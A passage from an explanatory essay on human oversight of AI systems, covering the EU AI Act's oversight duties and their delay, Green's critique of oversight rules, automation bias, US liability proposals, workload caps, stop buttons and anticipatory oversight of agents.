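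The European Commission's *Article 14* binds the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Operators must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to override any decision and stop the system, for instance with a button that brings it to a safe halt. The developer must also enable operators to "remain aware" of automation bias. All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives developers room to argue about how much they have to do.

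If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks make it harder for each reviewer to rely on the other, but both can still misread the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border officials.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Binding both companies is sensible because Laufer and colleagues' model showed that a weak rule for the downstream firm alone can lead the upstream firm to do less.

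The two articles place duties on the developer and the deployer, not on the operator personally. The fines for breaking those duties also fall on the developer and the deployer, so the Act doesn't itself create a moral crumple zone. But neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum workload, or protects an operator who stops a system their employer wants to keep running. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a deployer could give a well-trained person with full authority 500 cases a day, which allows just under a minute for each. A court would have to decide whether that person had the "necessary support".

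### The delay to 2027 and 2028

No deployer has had to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before the deadline. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

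The amendments did not change the wording of either article, but they weakened some related rules. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety laws that protect people equally well can replace parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 14.

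A high-risk system can also be exempt from the new duties if its developer put the same model on the market before the relevant date and doesn't significantly change its design. Developers therefore have a reason to release systems early and then leave them alone, even when a change would make them easier to oversee.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that people can't do what such policies require. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

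A government agency can get around a ban on purely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Some policies call for meaningful human involvement, but none of them defines it. Letting officials override an algorithm helps only if they override the right decisions. Police officers in London judged a face-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

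The experiments on reviewers described earlier support a weaker version of this argument. Reviewers miss many errors, but they usually catch some. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Even a reviewer who stops only 13.6% of dangerous commands is better than none, provided nobody takes more risk because the reviewer is there.

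Green also argues that governments do take more risk. Oversight rules make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. In the terms used earlier for AI releases, the argument is that $h$, the chance that an agency would have rejected the algorithm if there were no human oversight, exceeds $d$, the chance that the oversight prevents the harm.

Green's best example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and the court's concerns about errors and bias still apply if it does. If the court would otherwise have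 banned COMPAS, $h$ is 1, and judges' discretion would have to prevent all the harm from the scores to match a ban. But a ban would also have removed any benefit from the scores, and judges make biased decisions without them too.

Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective still had some control, since a match from such an unreliable system needs checking, but the chief knew the error rate and could have stopped using the system.

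Green gives several such examples but doesn't measure how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't promise human oversight. The survey therefore shows that governments rely on an assumption they haven't tested, but not how much extra risk they take because of it.

### Can anyone prove that oversight failed?

The final AI Act answers part of Green's objection by requiring effective oversight and overseers with competence, training and authority. An untrained clerk who approves everything would not meet that standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, goes further and argues that a developer hasn't complied if it warns operators about automation bias but never checks whether the warning works.

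Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that Article 14 of the Act makes only the developer responsible for awareness of automation bias. They think the deployer should have this duty instead, or at least share it, because the deployer controls some of the causes, such as workload. They think courts could read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26, because an overseer who doesn't know about automation bias arguably lacks the necessary competence. No court has yet ruled on this.

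Awareness may also achieve little. A developer could treat the duty as a requirement to put a warning in the manual, but a warning made no difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. A developer worried about fines might encourage operators to reject too much. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and anyone wrongly refused a job or a loan.

Proving a breach would be hard. One bad decision can't establish automation bias, because a person might have made the same mistake unaided. Re-running the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, including the time spent on each decision. Such an expert would look for evidence like the 1.2-second average at Cigna, although a slow reviewer may be biased too.

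There may not even be an agreed right answer to judge the overseer's decision against. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a hiring system is supposed to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. It picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer could treat this as unfair, or could reasonably decide that a gap of one person means little. The developer's 80% threshold doesn't determine what counts as discrimination under EU law.

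The Act also lets some systems avoid the high-risk rules because a person is involved. One exemption covers certain systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review". The developer decides whether a system qualifies, and no authority checks beforehand. The criteria don't define the reviewer's role. A company can therefore cite a human reviewer to avoid the rules that would have made the review effective, which is close to what Green feared.

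European courts can sometimes treat a decision as automated even when a person nominally reviewed it. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that this restriction applies if the final decision rests decisively on the score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. The ruling came after Green's survey, and it makes having a person click "approve" a much less reliable way around the restriction.

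When asked who oversees their company's AI, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. But a chart doesn't show whether the person named has the time or skill to do the job.

### Three ways to place liability

Fines punish a breach of the rules but don't compensate victims. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the EU had planned a separate directive on liability for AI but abandoned it in early 2025. In the United States, three measures would assign responsibility in quite different ways.

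Under the RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers who use AI would keep their legal duty to verify its output, according to her *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would give certain developers immunity from civil claims. This immunity would depend on developers disclosing how they trained and evaluated their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

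Whether this is a good bargain depends on who can prevent the harm more cheaply. Suppose an AI tool has a 5% chance each year of causing a clinic a $1 million loss. The developer could cut the chance to 2% with $15,000 of testing, while the clinic's doctors could cut it to 4% with $15,000 of extra checking. The testing would prevent $30,000 in losses on average and the checking only $10,000, so the developer should act. But a developer with immunity has no reason to, unless clinics will pay more for a safer tool. The bill's disclosure rules could help clinics compare tools. If the doctors could prevent the harm more cheaply, perhaps because they have information about the patient that the tool lacks, leaving liability with them would work well.

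The professional's ability to pay matters too. A doctor with malpractice insurance can compensate one patient, but not thousands harmed by the same fault at different clinics. In April 2026, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no co-sponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

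SB 1120, the California law on coverage denials now in force, requires a clinician to make the decision but regulates the insurer. The clinician can prevent a wrongful denial by reading the file, but the insurer decides how long they have to read it and has the money to pay for mistakes. Because the law sets no minimum review time, it changes the insurer's incentives only if regulators or courts examine how the reviews were done.

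The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would move liability towards developers by making them responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Developers can often prevent such actions through training and testing, and the largest ones can pay for most accidents. But if developers pay for all the harm, deployers have less reason to limit an agent's permissions, and the moral hazard moves from developer to deployer. Making deployers pay a share would reduce this problem. A developer could also argue that an action wasn't unintended if an engineer approved it, which may limit the draft's effect.

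A large enough disaster would cost more than any AI developer could pay. American nuclear law deals with the same problem by capping liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. They note that a cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage itself. The public bears any loss above the cap, so unless the certification is strict, the developer still has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

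These rules matter less to an ordinary employee than to an independent professional. In most legal systems, an employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, so an engineer's approval usually doesn't protect the company from a claim for damages, though it may protect the company's reputation or a manager's job. But a patient who sues a doctor in private practice may never sue the developer. So the insurance effect described at the start is probably stronger between companies and outside professionals than inside a single company, at least for losses that end up in court.

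### Proof that the reviewer can do the job

Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. It would then test how people work with the algorithm, starting with members of the public in a laboratory and moving on to the officials who would use it. Monitoring would continue after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

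None of the policies in Green's survey required such a test. The approval stage has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018. Researchers, including the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre, have run the experiments, so the method is feasible. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect the cost to make lawmakers reluctant to require it for every high-risk system.

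The cost depends heavily on how realistic the test is. If the test uses 100 planted errors, as in the earlier calculation, and one case in ten contains an error, reviewers must read 1,000 cases. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, that costs about $4,200. But reviewers may do better when errors are so common. At a more realistic four errors in 1,000, the test needs 25,000 cases and costs about $104,000. A large bank could afford this, but a small company probably couldn't, especially if it had to repeat it after every major update. Developers could share the cost by testing a standard arrangement once for many customers, though the result wouldn't cover a customer that gave its reviewers less time.

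### Limits on workload

A cap on workload is easier to check than a catch rate. The United States already limits people who screen cervical smears for signs of cancer to 100 slides a day, which works out to an average of nearly five minutes per slide over an eight-hour day.

If an insurer's doctors earn $150 an hour, a five-minute minimum would add about $12.50 to the cost of each refusal. Cigna's 300,000 refusals would cost $3.75 million, compared with about $15,000 at 1.2 seconds each. Policyholders might pay some of this through higher premiums. But the insurer might also decide that small claims aren't worth the expense of refusing, which would help patients.

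A minimum time doesn't guarantee attention, since a doctor can leave a file open and look at something else. It is also unclear what a cap should limit. Ancker's study suggests that limiting prompts per task might do more good than limiting hours.

### Power to stop without a penalty

A stop button is of little use if the operator will get into trouble for pressing it. Suppose stopping a system for an hour costs a company $500, and an accident would cost $1 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above one in 2,000, so nearly all justified stops will look like false alarms afterwards. An operator whose manager complains about each one will soon wait for much stronger evidence before stopping the system.

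Some organisations have added a penalty for overriding the algorithm. Green describes programmes in which officials must justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, while agreeing takes no extra effort. This may prevent arbitrary overrides, such as judges detaining people the algorithm would release, and Green thinks it deserves testing. But it also gives busy officials a reason to agree. Requiring a short explanation for a random sample of all decisions would be more neutral.

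Toyota's assembly workers have long been able to pull a cord to signal a problem and stop the line. Stopping the line loses production, and people who no longer have a reason to avoid stopping it will sometimes do so needlessly. A company can look for patterns in these stops without punishing anyone for a single mistake. The AI Act gives operators a stop button and requires them to have authority, but protection from an angry employer would have to come from employment law or the company's own rules.

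### Liability for those who set the conditions

Courts can already ask whether a company should have taken a precaution that its industry usually skips. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, the company in the earlier example should have bought the test environment, and the engineer's approval of the fatal command would not excuse its failure to do so.

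In oversight, this would make employers responsible for impossible workloads, missing information and poor training. Air France, for example, was convicted partly for inadequate training, although it is appealing. Companies would have to keep better records and might face weak claims from people who were just careless. Green would therefore still hold operators partly responsible, but less so when they couldn't reasonably have done what their employer expected. Under that rule, the Uber operator in Tempe would still be responsible for streaming television, and Uber would be responsible for removing her colleague.

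When an agent takes many small actions, responsibility may have to attach to an earlier decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. Approving each one would cancel the benefit of the agent, so the researcher should instead set rules and limits in advance, specify when the agent must ask, and revise the rules after inspecting its logs. If something goes wrong, the researcher must answer for it even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

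This is a philosophical proposal about moral responsibility, and the paper doesn't test whether people can write good enough rules. Baum and colleagues discuss how setting rules may give someone only an illusion of control. Their researcher also chooses both the agent and its limits, so the argument, like Brandwine's proposal at Amazon, is much weaker for an employee who can't change either.
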